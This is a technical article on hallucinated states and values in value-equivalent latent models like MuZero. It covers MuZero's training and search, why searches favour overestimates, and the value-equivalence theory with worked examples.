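# Hallucination in value-equivalent latent models such as MuZero

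## What a value-equivalent model learns and what it means for it to hallucinate

A value-equivalent model is a learned substitute for an environment that an agent uses for planning. For a stated set of policies and value functions, it yields the same value calculations as the real environment, whatever else it gets wrong. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced the best-known example, DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules, and it set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games. It chooses moves by searching through imagined futures, which it represents as lists of numbers and never turns back into a board or a screen. In this setting, hallucination means that some of the imagined situations could not arise in reality, or that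 the predicted rewards would not arrive.

In reinforcement learning, the field MuZero belongs to, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. In the Atari game Breakout, the state is the arrangement of ball, paddle and bricks, the actions move the paddle, and the reward is the points scored. The agent usually receives only an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and a single picture does not show which way the ball is moving. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

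The value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Later rewards normally count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here x is the starting state, π is the policy, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the rewards. On Atari, MuZero uses γ = 0.997, so a reward a hundred steps later counts for about 74% as much. In board games, MuZero uses no discounting and gets a single reward at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The discounted sum of rewards from one run of play is a return, and a value is an average of returns.

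An agent can learn its policy and values directly from experience, or it can learn a model of the environment and try out actions inside the model. Such a model can predict the next observation, but Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that a model that has to reconstruct the observation retains everything about the environment, including background irrelevant to the task. Their alternative, which MuZero shares, is to predict only the task's rewards or costs.

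### MuZero's networks, training and search

AlphaZero planned with the true rules of the game. MuZero has three neural networks in their place.

The representation network h takes in recent observations and outputs a latent state, the vector of numbers in which the model represents a situation. For Atari, its input is the last 32 colour screens at 96 by 96 pixels, along with the last 32 actions, and its output is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The screens contain 884,736 pixel values, and the latent state contains 9,216 numbers. An encoded state is a latent state that h computes directly from a real observation.

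The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. Applying g repeatedly, one action at a time, unrolls the model into the future without new observations. Each latent state that g produces is an unrolled state. The network is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same next latent state.

The prediction network f takes any latent state, encoded or unrolled, and outputs a value and a policy prior (a set of suggested action probabilities).

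*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes latent states with two indices. The lower index gives the real time at which the model last received an observation, and the upper index counts the imagined steps since then. So $s_t^0$ is the encoded state at time t, and $s_t^3$ is the state that g reaches from it after three actions. The state $s_{t+3}^0$ represents the same moment as $s_t^3$, but h computes it from the actual observation at that time.

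Training works on stored sequences of past play. It picks a moment t, encodes the observation, and then feeds g the K actions that the agent really took next. Schrittwieser and colleagues set K to 5 in all their experiments. At each step it compares the model's outputs with targets, and it adjusts all three networks together to reduce the sum of the discrepancies:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left( L_k^{\text{reward}} + L_k^{\text{value}} + L_k^{\text{policy}} \right) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

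The reward term compares $r_t^k$, the reward predicted for step k, with $u_{t+k}$, the reward observed at that step. MuZero omits this term for board games, which give no reward until the end. The value term compares the predicted value v with a target z. In board games, z is the final result; on Atari, it is the next ten observed rewards plus a discounted value that the search computed ten steps later. The policy term compares the prior p with π, the share of the search's visits that each available action received at that step. The last term only keeps the networks' weights θ small.

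This formula doesn't use any observation as a target. The stored sequence includes the five screens that followed moment t, but training never checks an unrolled state against them. No term measures the distance between $s_t^k$ and the encoded state $s_{t+k}^0$ of the same moment either. This is deliberate. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that nothing requires the hidden state to match "the unknown, true state of the environment", and they present this as an advantage because the model then has far less to retain.

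The later observations still influence training indirectly. The search at time t+k started from the encoded state $s_{t+k}^0$, and its results became the targets for $s_t^k$. Training therefore pulls the outputs of f at the two latent states towards the same numbers. It does not pull the latent states themselves together, and f can give the same output for many different latent states because it reduces 9,216 numbers to one value and 18 action probabilities.

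To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current observation and grows a tree from it by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure that extends imagined action sequences one node at a time and averages the values found along them. The root of the tree holds an encoded state and every other node an unrolled one. Each simulation walks down from the root, at every node taking the action a with the highest score:

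$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average return found so far beneath that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $P_a$ is the probability that the policy prior gives it. $N_a$ counts the visits to that action, N counts the visits to all actions at the node, and c is a factor that stays near 1.25 in searches of this size. When the search reaches an action with no node beneath it, g computes the new latent state and reward, f supplies a value and a prior, and the search uses the result to update the average return of every action along the path. After 50 simulations on Atari, or 800 in a board game, MuZero picks its action in the real environment according to the visit counts at the root. The search therefore produces the behaviour policy, which is the policy that collects the training data.

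With so few simulations, the prior strongly affects which actions the search tries. After 49 visits to a node, an untried action with a prior of 1% and a Q of zero scores about 0.01 × 7 × 1.25, or 0.09. The search won't try that action while another scores higher.

Below the root, MuZero's search has no contact with the environment. AlphaZero used the rules of the game at every node, whereas MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the prior being small for moves that never occur in the training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value. Training unrolls the model for five steps, but branches of the search can go deeper.

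Researchers continue to build on this kind of planning. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), for example, keeps MuZero's kind of search in latent space but replaces the single latent vector with a set of slots for separate objects. Outside games, MuZero has been used for rate control in the VP9 video format, which means deciding how many bits to use for each part of a video. He and colleagues cite this work when they list video compression among the practical applications of deep reinforcement learning.

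### Hallucinated states and hallucinated values

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) formally defines hallucination for latent models in general. $R_k$ is the set of states that the real environment could reach from a given starting state by a given list of k actions, and a predicted state is hallucinated if it falls outside $R_k$. It may be a state that no action could produce, such as an agent halfway through a wall, or one that some other action would have produced. The size of a prediction's numerical error therefore does not determine whether it is hallucinated.

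Such errors are not visible in the prediction itself. In a maze experiment, Alrasheed and colleagues ran a model forward, using each prediction as the input to the next. By the seventeenth step, the imagined agent was in a part of the maze that the real agent never visited. The predicted vector of numbers still looked ordinary, and the mistake carried forward into later predictions.

The same definition suits MuZero. A hallucinated state is an unrolled state that corresponds to no situation the real environment could reach by the same actions. If a search followed an illegal chess move, for instance, g would still output a latent state, but no legal position would correspond to it. It is unclear, however, what "correspond" means for MuZero's latent vectors, because nobody has assigned them a meaning. The models in *MEND* predict visual features from an encoder that was fixed beforehand, which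 gives every latent state an outside reference, whereas MuZero's encoder changes along with the rest of the network.

An unrolled state could be said to correspond to a situation if it lies close to that situation's encoded state, or if g and f produce the same outputs from it as from the encoded state under every later sequence of actions. These definitions can disagree. A model might store the same information in different coordinates depending on whether a latent state came from h or g, and work well with both, yet all its unrolled states would look hallucinated if judged by distance. If judged by outputs, a state could merge two situations that a person would never confuse and still count as sound. In practice, researchers use distance or the output of a decoder (a network that turns a latent state back into an observation), and either can mislead.

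A hallucinated value is a return that the model predicts from unrolled states but that the real environment does not deliver under the same actions. The phrase has been used in work on Dyna, an older design in which an agent updates its value estimates using experience simulated by a model. According to *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020), the problem arises when the model produces a next state that the agent can never reach. That state's value estimate is arbitrary because no real experience ever corrects it, and the agent then updates the values of real states towards it. The paper's hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states impedes learning.

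MuZero is less exposed than Dyna to errors in the values of unrolled states, because it discards the search tree and its averages after each move. But on Atari, the value target ends with the search's own estimate from ten steps later, which keeps almost full weight after discounting (0.997^10 ≈ 0.97). The search's overestimates of unrolled states can therefore pass into the next round of training. This can't happen to values in the board-game version, because it trains them on final results. It also can't happen in MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that reprocesses old games, because the last part of its value target comes from applying the prediction function f to an encoded state.

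A model can hallucinate a state and still predict the right value. For example, it may place the imagined agent in the wrong corner of a maze but predict the correct reward. It may also represent the situation accurately and predict the wrong value.

### Errors that training permits and errors that it fails to remove

The remedy for an error in an unrolled state depends on whether the training objective penalises it. A permitted error is an error in the dynamics that leaves every quantity in the objective correct. Unlimited data and a network of any size would not remove it, because correcting it would not lower the loss, so it requires a different objective. A fitting error is a failure to meet the objective because of limited data, capacity or optimisation, and more data or a larger network can reduce it.

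The less the training targets constrain a model, the more errors it can make without increasing its loss. MuZero's average score was zero on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Suppose the training data also contained no rewards. A model that predicts a reward and value of 0 everywhere would then satisfy the reward and value terms exactly, and its latent states could be anything from which f can still predict the search's visit proportions.

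Tian and colleagues identified a less extreme case in a mathematical setting close to MuZero. They studied linear quadratic Gaussian control, a textbook problem in which a matrix moves the state forward, noise disturbs it, and the cost is a quadratic function of state and action. Rotating the latent state does not change these costs. A learner that fits its encoder to current costs and its dynamics to costs one step ahead may therefore learn the two in different coordinates, which they call coordinate misalignment.

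In this invented example, a model predicts the cost correctly one step ahead but not two. The state is a pair of numbers, and its cost is the sum of their squares. The real dynamics halve the first number and set the second to zero, so the state moves from (10, 0) to (5, 0) and then (2.5, 0), with costs of 25 and 6.25. The learned dynamics do the same and then rotate the result by 90 degrees. From (10, 0) they lead to (0, 5), where the cost is also 25, and the predicted cost one step ahead is correct from every starting state. A second step leads to (0, 0), where the predicted cost is 0 but the true cost is 6.25.

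The loss permits this error if it covers only one step of prediction, but not if it covers two. Tian and colleagues point out that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting costs over several steps. Their own algorithm instead fits a matrix that maps predicted next states onto encoded ones. They prove that, with this correction, a MuZero-style learner comes close to the best possible controller, with an excess cost that shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the data.

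This proof counts against the claim that learning a model from costs alone is unsound in principle, but it may not extend to MuZero. It assumes a linear, stable system and data from random control inputs that push the system in every direction. MuZero gathers its data by choosing actions with its own searches, and on Atari it makes those choices greedier in two stages during training.

The choice of data also makes the two kinds of error less distinct. The objective averages over sequences that the behaviour policy generates. An action that the policy never takes has no weight in that average, so g can output any latent state for it and the error is permitted. If the policy takes the action once in ten thousand moves, a mistake about it is a fitting error, but it barely increases the loss. The two errors may be equally bad for a planner considering that action.

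Trained MuZero models contain fitting errors. He et al. found that they mispredicted returns even for their own behaviour policy, and within the number of steps used in training. So a wrong prediction does not by itself show that value equivalence is too weak a goal, since the model may not have achieved it.

### What remains to compare when there is no picture

A model that generates images is usually checked by comparing its predicted images with the real ones. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) sorts the failures of such models this way. Some appear before any prediction begins, as when the model encodes an unfamiliar maze and reconstructs it with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a different maze from training. In others, the rollout looks plausible but ignores the action, or it includes an impossible event, such as the ball in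 Pong teleporting back into play after a point. These failures are visible in the images, but MuZero has no network that produces images, so its predictions can't be checked this way.

Predicted rewards can still be compared with real ones. At every step of an unrolled sequence, g outputs a predicted reward, and if the agent carries out the same actions, the environment returns the actual reward. This comparison is exact and needs no interpretation, but it provides little information in games with sparse rewards and none in the middle of a board game.

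Returns summarise the same information over a stretch of play. He and colleagues take an action sequence of length h and define the value prediction error as the gap between the discounted rewards that it really earns and those that the model predicts:

$$\left|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k} - \sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}r_t^{k}\right|$$

In a simulator that can return to a saved state, a researcher can compute this for any sequence, including ones the agent would never choose. It is probably the most useful available test, because it measures what a planner uses. It misses any error whose effect on rewards comes after step h. For example, a model that loses track of the ball in Breakout passes the test until the ball should have hit a brick.

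The remaining comparison is between an unrolled state $s_t^k$ and the encoded state $s_{t+k}^0$ of the observation that actually followed. Both are vectors of the same length and inputs to the same network f, so the distance between them is easy to compute, but it is hard to interpret. MuZero rescales every latent state to run from 0 to 1, but a distance of 0.1 still has no meaning in terms of balls or bricks, and in the rotation example a large distance goes with a perfect one-step prediction. The distance becomes more informative if training includes a consistency loss, absent from the original MuZero, that pulls the unrolled state towards the encoded one.

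Even with better-behaved latent states, distance is a proxy for membership in the reachable set, which Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge nobody can observe directly. They label predictions by latent error and split them at the median, so half of all predictions count as wrong by construction. They defend the proxy for their deterministic environments, where an action sequence has only one true outcome, but warn that in stochastic environments it would count valid alternative futures as wrong.

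Each of these comparisons also requires executing the actions in the environment. During ordinary play, MuZero executes one action, receives a new observation, encodes it and starts a new search. This prevents errors in one tree from building up in the next. It also means that most unrolled states in any tree lie on branches the agent never follows, so there are no observations to encode and compare them with.

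### Why a search picks out overestimates

Planning with a model is unsafe even if its errors average out to zero, because a planner searches for the highest prediction rather than sampling predictions at random. A prediction can be the highest either because the action is good or because the error happens to be large and positive.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that n actions all have the same true value, and that the model's estimate of each carries an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The estimate of any particular action is right on average. The estimate of the best-looking action exceeds its true value by the expected maximum of n such errors:

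$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For 4 actions this comes to about 1.03σ, and for 18, the full set of Atari actions, about 1.82σ. Growth is slow after that: for 1,000 options the figure is about 3.24σ.

In that case the mistake does no damage, since all the actions are equally good and the agent only gets less value than it predicted. Errors do damage when they outweigh a difference in true value between actions. The agent will nearly always find an action that is better than the rest by many σ, but if the advantage is a fraction of σ, it will often choose another action whose error happens to be more favorable. Choosing a plan because the model wrongly rates it above a better one is called model exploitation. Errors that all actions share do not contribute,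 because they cancel in the comparison. Some of MuZero's errors are presumably of this kind, since the same networks evaluate every action.

The problem is worse when the model's errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose four actions have equal true value. Three are common in the training data, and their value estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fourth is rare, and its error has a standard deviation of 1. The rare action gets the highest estimate about 47% of the time, compared with 25% if the errors were equal, and when it does, the model overrates it by about 0.85 on average. A search for high values therefore favours the actions about which the model has the least evidence, which the training objective constrains least or not at all.

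A single overestimated value affects MuZero's search less than it would affect a plain maximum, because MuZero averages the returns found beneath an action. A leaf that is too high by 10 raises the average of a branch with 20 visits by only 0.5. The selection rule then sends more simulations to that branch, and if the values deeper down are accurate, they reduce the error further. If the deeper values are also too high, which is likely when g computes the deeper states from a hallucinated one, the extra visits don't correct the error.

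The policy prior protects the agent more dependably. He et al. found that it steers the search towards actions where the model is more accurate, because the prior imitates the behaviour policy, which supplied the training data. An agent that keeps playing can also correct its overestimates, because when it acts on one, the lower real rewards enter the training data.

In some settings these safeguards seem to be enough. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained Go program up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still performed about as well as a search that used the true rules. On Atari, more search helped only up to about 100 simulations per move. Beyond that, performance stayed level or fell slightly. They suggest that the model is less accurate on Atari than in Go, but they did not test this explanation.

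## What the theory permits: correct values with wrong transitions

A model can have correct values but wrong transitions because different transition rules can produce the same values. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) formalized this idea, and two later papers extended it. The theory assumes that the agent can see the environment's state, and that the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. A model is then a reward function and a transition rule over those same states. MuZero's learned latent states don't fit this description neatly, but the theory still explains which errors a perfectly trained model could keep and when they would harm planning.

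### Equal Bellman updates

Planning algorithms compute values by repeating one small calculation. Take any function v that assigns a number to every state, and treat v(s) as a guess at the reward still to come from s. The Bellman update for a policy π replaces that guess with the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

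Here A is the action that π chooses at s, and S′ is the state that follows. With repeated updates, any initial guess converges to the true value function of π. A model's version of the update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}$, uses the model's rewards and transitions instead of the real ones.

Now choose a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱. A model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to these sets if

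$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}v = \mathcal{T}_{\pi}v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The definition compares only the results of updates, so a model can satisfy it and still predict the wrong next state if v has the same value there as at the right one. When transitions are random, the model can also predict the wrong probabilities if they give the same average of v.

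Every pair of a policy in Π and a function in 𝒱 adds one equation per state. Enlarging either set adds equations without removing any, so the class of acceptable models can only shrink or stay the same. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of functions already in 𝒱 leaves the class unchanged, because the model's average of the weighted sum is correct whenever its averages of the individual functions are.

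For an environment with finitely many states and actions, Grimm and colleagues put a limit on how much freedom remains. If the rewards are known, Π contains m policies and 𝒱 contains k functions, with no redundancy in either set, the dimension of the set of acceptable transition rules is at most

$$|S|\left(|S||A| - mk\right)$$

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, a transition rule has 40,000 probabilities, of which 39,600 are free because the probabilities for each state and action sum to 1. Four policies that between them cover every action, combined with ten functions, bring the limit down to 36,000. With 100 functions it reaches zero, and only the true transitions remain. But with a single policy, even 100 functions leave a limit of 30,000. If that policy always takes the same action in a given state, the equations constrain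 one action in four and leave the other three open, however many functions training uses.

The freedom to get transitions wrong helps when a model is too small to reproduce every detail of the environment. Grimm and colleagues proved that the maximum-likelihood transition model can fail to be value equivalent even when another model in the same family is.

They also tested the two approaches on Four Rooms (a gridworld of connected rooms), Catch (a game of catching a falling object) and Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a cart). They collected data with random actions, trained models of limited capacity with each method, planned in the models and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and in Four Rooms and Catch the advantage was greatest when the models were most restricted. The tasks are small, but the results are evidence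 against treating every wrong transition as a defect.

### A search that goes one step too deep

In this invented example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the model gets one transition wrong. At state s, action b gives a reward of 6 and ends the game. Action a gives a reward of 0 and leads to state x, but the model predicts that it leads to state y. At x and y, the agent can go left or right, and either move ends the game. Going left gives a reward of 5 at both states, while going right gives 0 at x and 10 at y. The model predicts all of these rewards correctly, perhaps because some earlier games started at x and y.

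The behaviour policy plays a and then goes left. Its real return is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the model predicts 4.5. The reward at each step is also correct, so more data from this policy would never reveal that the model has the wrong destination for a.

The model even supports some improvement on the behaviour policy. A one-step lookahead scores each action at s using the behaviour policy's value for the next state. That value is 5 at both x and y, so a scores 4.5 and b scores 6. The lookahead therefore picks b, which is the best choice in reality. Formally, the model is value equivalent for *every* policy, provided 𝒱 contains only the behaviour policy's value function.

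A two-step search picks the best move at the second state instead of assuming that the agent will go left. At y the best move is right, which gives a reward of 10, so the search values a at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and picks it over b. If the agent then follows the plan without observing x, it goes right at x and gets 0. If it observes x and plans again, as MuZero would, it goes left and gets 4.5. Both are worse than the 6 from b.

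In this example, y is a hallucinated state because the agent can't reach it from s by playing a. The 9 is a hallucinated value, and choosing a over b is model exploitation. The error behind all three is a permitted error as long as training uses only the behaviour policy.

Grimm and colleagues gave a condition that rules this out. Planning in the model leads to the same solution as planning in the environment if the model's Bellman updates match the environment's for every policy and every function in a set that is closed under those updates. "Closed" means that an update never produces a function outside the set. The example violates this condition because one update for a policy that goes right produces 0 at x and 10 at y, whereas the model is reliable only for functions that are equal at the two states. The two-step search then applies the model's wrong transition to this function.

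Replanning reduces the damage here, but it can also preserve the error. Each time the agent plays a, it sees x, goes left and records a reward of 5, which matches the model. Going right at x would expose the mistake, but that move looks bad once the agent reaches x, so the agent can go on expecting 9 and receiving 4.5. MuZero sometimes chooses actions that its search visited less often, so it would probably go right at x eventually. The training sequence would then contain a reward of 0 where the model predicts 10, and the loss would penalise the error.

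### How much depends on a tie

The example needs x and y to have exactly the same value under the behaviour policy. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) studies when values determine the transitions and when such ties leave them undetermined. It illustrates this with a maze where the only reward is for reaching a goal. The best achievable value of a position is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal. The value of an action shows whether it brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which position the agent enters if several are the same distance away.

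Without ties, correct values are much more informative. In a deterministic environment, the value of an action equals the reward on entering the next state plus the discounted value of that state. If this sum is different for every possible next state, only one state matches the action's value. Letcher and colleagues proved that a single "generic" goal is enough to identify the transitions in a finite deterministic environment, so a reward function chosen at random would almost never create a tie. With random transitions, one goal is not enough in general, and their guarantee needs at least as many goals as there are states.

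So permitted errors of this kind may be rarer in deterministic environments than the example suggests. But games do not have random reward functions. Every won chess position has a value of 1 under perfect play, and in games with sparse rewards many states can have equal values. The result also assumes a known list of states to match against, while MuZero learns its latent states and values together.

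A near-tie causes almost as much trouble. If left gives a reward of 5.1 at y instead of 5, the model predicts 4.59 for the behaviour policy when the true value is 4.5. The mistake is now a fitting error and shows up in the training loss. But the difference is only 0.09, and a network with many other things to learn could easily fail to correct it. The two-step search would still predict 9 and choose a. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to how badly a planner can go wrong.

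### Correct values for whole policies

The original definition checks a single update. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed it by checking only the result after k updates:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}^{k}v = \mathcal{T}_{\pi}^{k}v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

They called this order-k value equivalence. If 𝒱 is closed under the real updates and a model is correct after every k updates, it is also correct after any multiple of k. The reverse does not hold, because a model can be wrong after one step and right after two if the mistakes cancel. Higher orders can therefore admit more models.

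As k grows without limit, the initial function v stops mattering, since repeated updates turn every function into the policy's value function. The requirement becomes simply that the model gives each policy in Π its true value in every state:

$$\tilde{v}_{\pi} = v_{\pi} \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

This is proper value equivalence, and it no longer requires a choice of functions. It also has a one-step form, in which a model is proper value equivalent for π if one update in the model leaves π's true value function unchanged. The model's update for each policy has to be correct only on that policy's own value function, not on those of other policies.

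Only the true model satisfies ordinary value equivalence for all policies and all functions, but many models can satisfy proper value equivalence for all policies. If the state includes a background image that never affects rewards, the model can change the background arbitrarily without changing any values. Grimm and colleagues also found a less obvious case in a version of Four Rooms with random transitions. They trained a model to give every policy its true value and then ran the environment's best policy inside it. In the model, the agent made many diagonal moves, which the real environment does not allow, but the values were correct because the errors balanced out. The states these moves produced are hallucinated under the definition used here, but they do not harm a planner that uses exact values.

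The central result is that proper value equivalence for all *deterministic* policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, is sufficient for optimal planning. Every finite environment has an optimal deterministic policy. If the model gives all deterministic policies their true values, the one with the highest value in the model also has the highest value in reality. This argument does not require the model's transitions to be correct.

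In the example there are eight deterministic policies, since the agent has two choices at each of three states. The model is correct for the four that play b, which earn 6 from s. It is correct for only one of the four that play a:

| Move at x | Move at y | Real return from s after a | Model's return from s after a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Left | Right | 4.5 | 9 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 4.5 |
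| Right | Right | 0 | 9 |

The model correctly values five of the eight policies, including the best policy and the behaviour policy. Planning fails because the model values two of the other three above the best one. Leaving a single policy out of the set that the model must value correctly can be enough to cause a failure. Grimm and colleagues explain that if the omitted policy is the only optimal one, the model may underrate it and recommend another.

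There are too many deterministic policies to check one by one. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁶⁰. A training method therefore has to rely on a small subset, and the guarantee does not cover what a planner does outside that subset.

### MuZero's loss and its single policy

The 2021 paper connects this theory to MuZero through a simplified version of its loss. The simplified loss adds up the squared errors in the predicted rewards and values over K unrolled steps. Let L be its average over the states that the behaviour policy π visits, and let D be the root-mean-square gap, over the same states, between π's true values and what the model produces from them in K updates. If D is zero, the model is proper value equivalent for π in those states. The result has the form

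$$D^2 \le C\,L, \qquad C = q\,(q+K+2), \qquad q = \gamma^{K}\,\frac{g+\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma^{n}}$$

Here n is the number of real rewards in each value target, and g limits how far the value network's worst error can exceed its typical error. Reducing the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on how far the model is from proper value equivalence for the behaviour policy.

The proof splits D into errors that the loss measures. One is the value network's error, which the loss limits by comparing the network's predictions with targets n steps ahead. The others are the model's errors in the rewards along the way and in the value at step K. Each appears in the loss as a squared difference, so the loss can't be small if any of them is large.

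The proof of this result simplifies MuZero in several ways. On Atari, MuZero predicts a distribution over value ranges and trains it with a different type of loss from the one the proof assumes. The proof also treats the search's value estimates as equal to the value network's, although the search is meant to improve on the network's estimates. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out many details.

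The constant C is also large. With MuZero's Atari settings (γ = 0.997, K = 5, n = 10) and g = 1, the most favourable value, C is about 4,760. An average loss of 0.0001 would then guarantee only that D is below 0.69. This is an upper bound, so the true gap could be much smaller. But the guarantee is strong only when the loss is extremely close to zero, and trained MuZero models contain fitting errors.

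A more basic limitation is that the bound covers only one policy, while optimal planning needs it to cover all deterministic policies. This would remain true even if the loss were zero. In the example, the model has no error for the behaviour policy, but the two-step search still chooses the wrong action.

The earlier paper by Grimm and colleagues gives a more favourable account of MuZero. It describes MuZero's training as value equivalence for many action sequences drawn from the agent's policy, and for many functions, because the network predicts policy probabilities as well as values. Grimm and colleagues conjecture that this variety may approximately cover what planning requires, and that it perhaps explains why MuZero outperforms related methods.

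The two accounts are compatible because the behaviour policy changes during training and is partly random. Stored games from older policies can cover actions that the current policy avoids. The policy term, which the simplified loss omits, can penalise further errors. If earlier searches at y had favoured going right, the policy prior would favour right at y, while the training target for the state after a would come from a search at x, which favours left. A model that confused x with y could no longer match both targets. In the example, the policy term doesn't help because the behaviour policy goes left at both states.

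If the narrow range of policies is a problem in practice, training on more policies should improve results. In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues tested this on the 57 Atari games. They periodically saved copies of the agent's policy and value function during training. They then added a loss term that required the model to predict the old policies' values too, with a correction because the current policy had collected the data. Their baseline was a MuZero without a store of old games, trained on 500 million frames instead of the original's 20 billion.

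The extra term gave a small but significant improvement in the median score relative to human players. This supports the theory only weakly, because a comparison of game scores cannot show whether the model rated unfamiliar plans more accurately or the additional targets simply helped the network to learn. Storing old games may also bring some of the same benefit, according to the paper.

### Allowing for approximate values

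Until 2022, the theory offered a planning guarantee only for models that satisfied its equations exactly for all deterministic policies. *Approximate Value Equivalence*, by Grimm, Barreto and Singh, replaced the equations with tolerances, so a model qualifies if the results of k updates in the model and k updates in the environment differ by at most ε in every state.

The starting point is a bound on how much value an agent can lose by planning with wrong values. Suppose the model's value for every policy is within E of the true value. The model then underestimates the best policy's value by at most E. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value in the model, and the model overestimates that policy's value by at most E. The agent therefore loses at most 2E compared with the best policy.

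In the example, the largest error is 9, for the policy that plays a and goes right at both x and y. The bound guarantees that the agent loses at most 18, although no return in this game exceeds 10. An agent that replans at x actually loses 1.5.

The paper's main theorem extends this to models trained on any set of functions. The loss from planning is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^{k}}\;\min_{c\ge 1}\left(c\,\epsilon + 2\gamma^{k}\beta_c\right)$$

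where β_c measures how badly the functions in 𝒱 cover the value functions of all policies. To find it, one takes the weighted sums of functions in 𝒱 whose weights add up to 1 and whose absolute weights add up to at most c. For each policy's value function, one then finds the closest such sum, and β_c is the largest of the resulting distances. A larger c makes more sums available but also multiplies the model's error.

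In the example, ε is 0 and 𝒱 contains one function, whose value is 5 at both x and y. Other policies have values of 0 at x or 10 at y, so β_c is 5. With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem permits a loss of 2/0.1 × 2 × 0.9 × 5 = 180. The model fits its training function perfectly, but this adds nothing to the guarantee because that function is too far from the others that planning might need.

The approximate theory also covers agents that have to estimate the value functions in 𝒱, as every real agent does. If the estimates for all policies are within η of the truth, the loss from planning is at most

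$$\frac{2\left(\epsilon + 2\gamma^{k}\eta\right)}{1-\gamma^{k}}$$

At γ = 0.997 and k = 5 this is about 134ε + 264η. An error of 0.1 in the value estimates therefore permits a planning loss of about 26, even if the model reproduces those estimates perfectly. This is a worst case and a poor guide to typical performance, but it shows how errors in the training targets carry over to the planner.

Training on as many functions as possible does not always help a small model plan. In the same paper, Grimm and colleagues trained models of Four Rooms with between 1 and 19 randomly generated functions, and varied the models' capacity by limiting the rank of their transition matrices. Over ten runs per setting, some of the lowest-capacity models planned better with fewer functions. A small model can fit a few functions well, but fitting many badly sometimes makes its planning worse. For a network of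 limited size, adding constraints may therefore remove some errors that the theory permits but introduce fitting errors.

### When a model ranks policies wrongly

A planner can manage without correct values if the model puts the policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition of model exploitation on this observation. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in the environment, averaged over starting states, and J̃(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

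$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi)$$

The example contains such a pair of policies. The behaviour policy is worth 4.5 in both the environment and the model, while playing a and then always going right is worth 0 in the environment and 9 in the model. The second policy is therefore 4.5 better than the first in the model but 4.5 worse in the environment.

This is broader than the model exploitation discussed so far, because an inverted pair counts even if the planner never chooses either policy.

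The paper's main theorem is that inverted pairs are almost unavoidable when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. Unless all policies have the same value in the environment or in the model, the model either ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does or inverts at least one pair.

The proof considers small changes to the action probabilities. At each policy, one direction of change raises the real value fastest, and one raises the model's value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form an inverted pair. If the directions agree throughout the open set, the mathematical form of value functions implies that they agree for all policies, so the two rankings are identical.

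Restricting the agent to sensible policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within a small margin of the best one and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. It does not cover finite sets of policies. The paper gives a two-state task with three policies: one always earns the reward, one never does, and one earns it in only one of the states. Their ranking is the same under every possible transition rule, so a wrong model can't reverse it.

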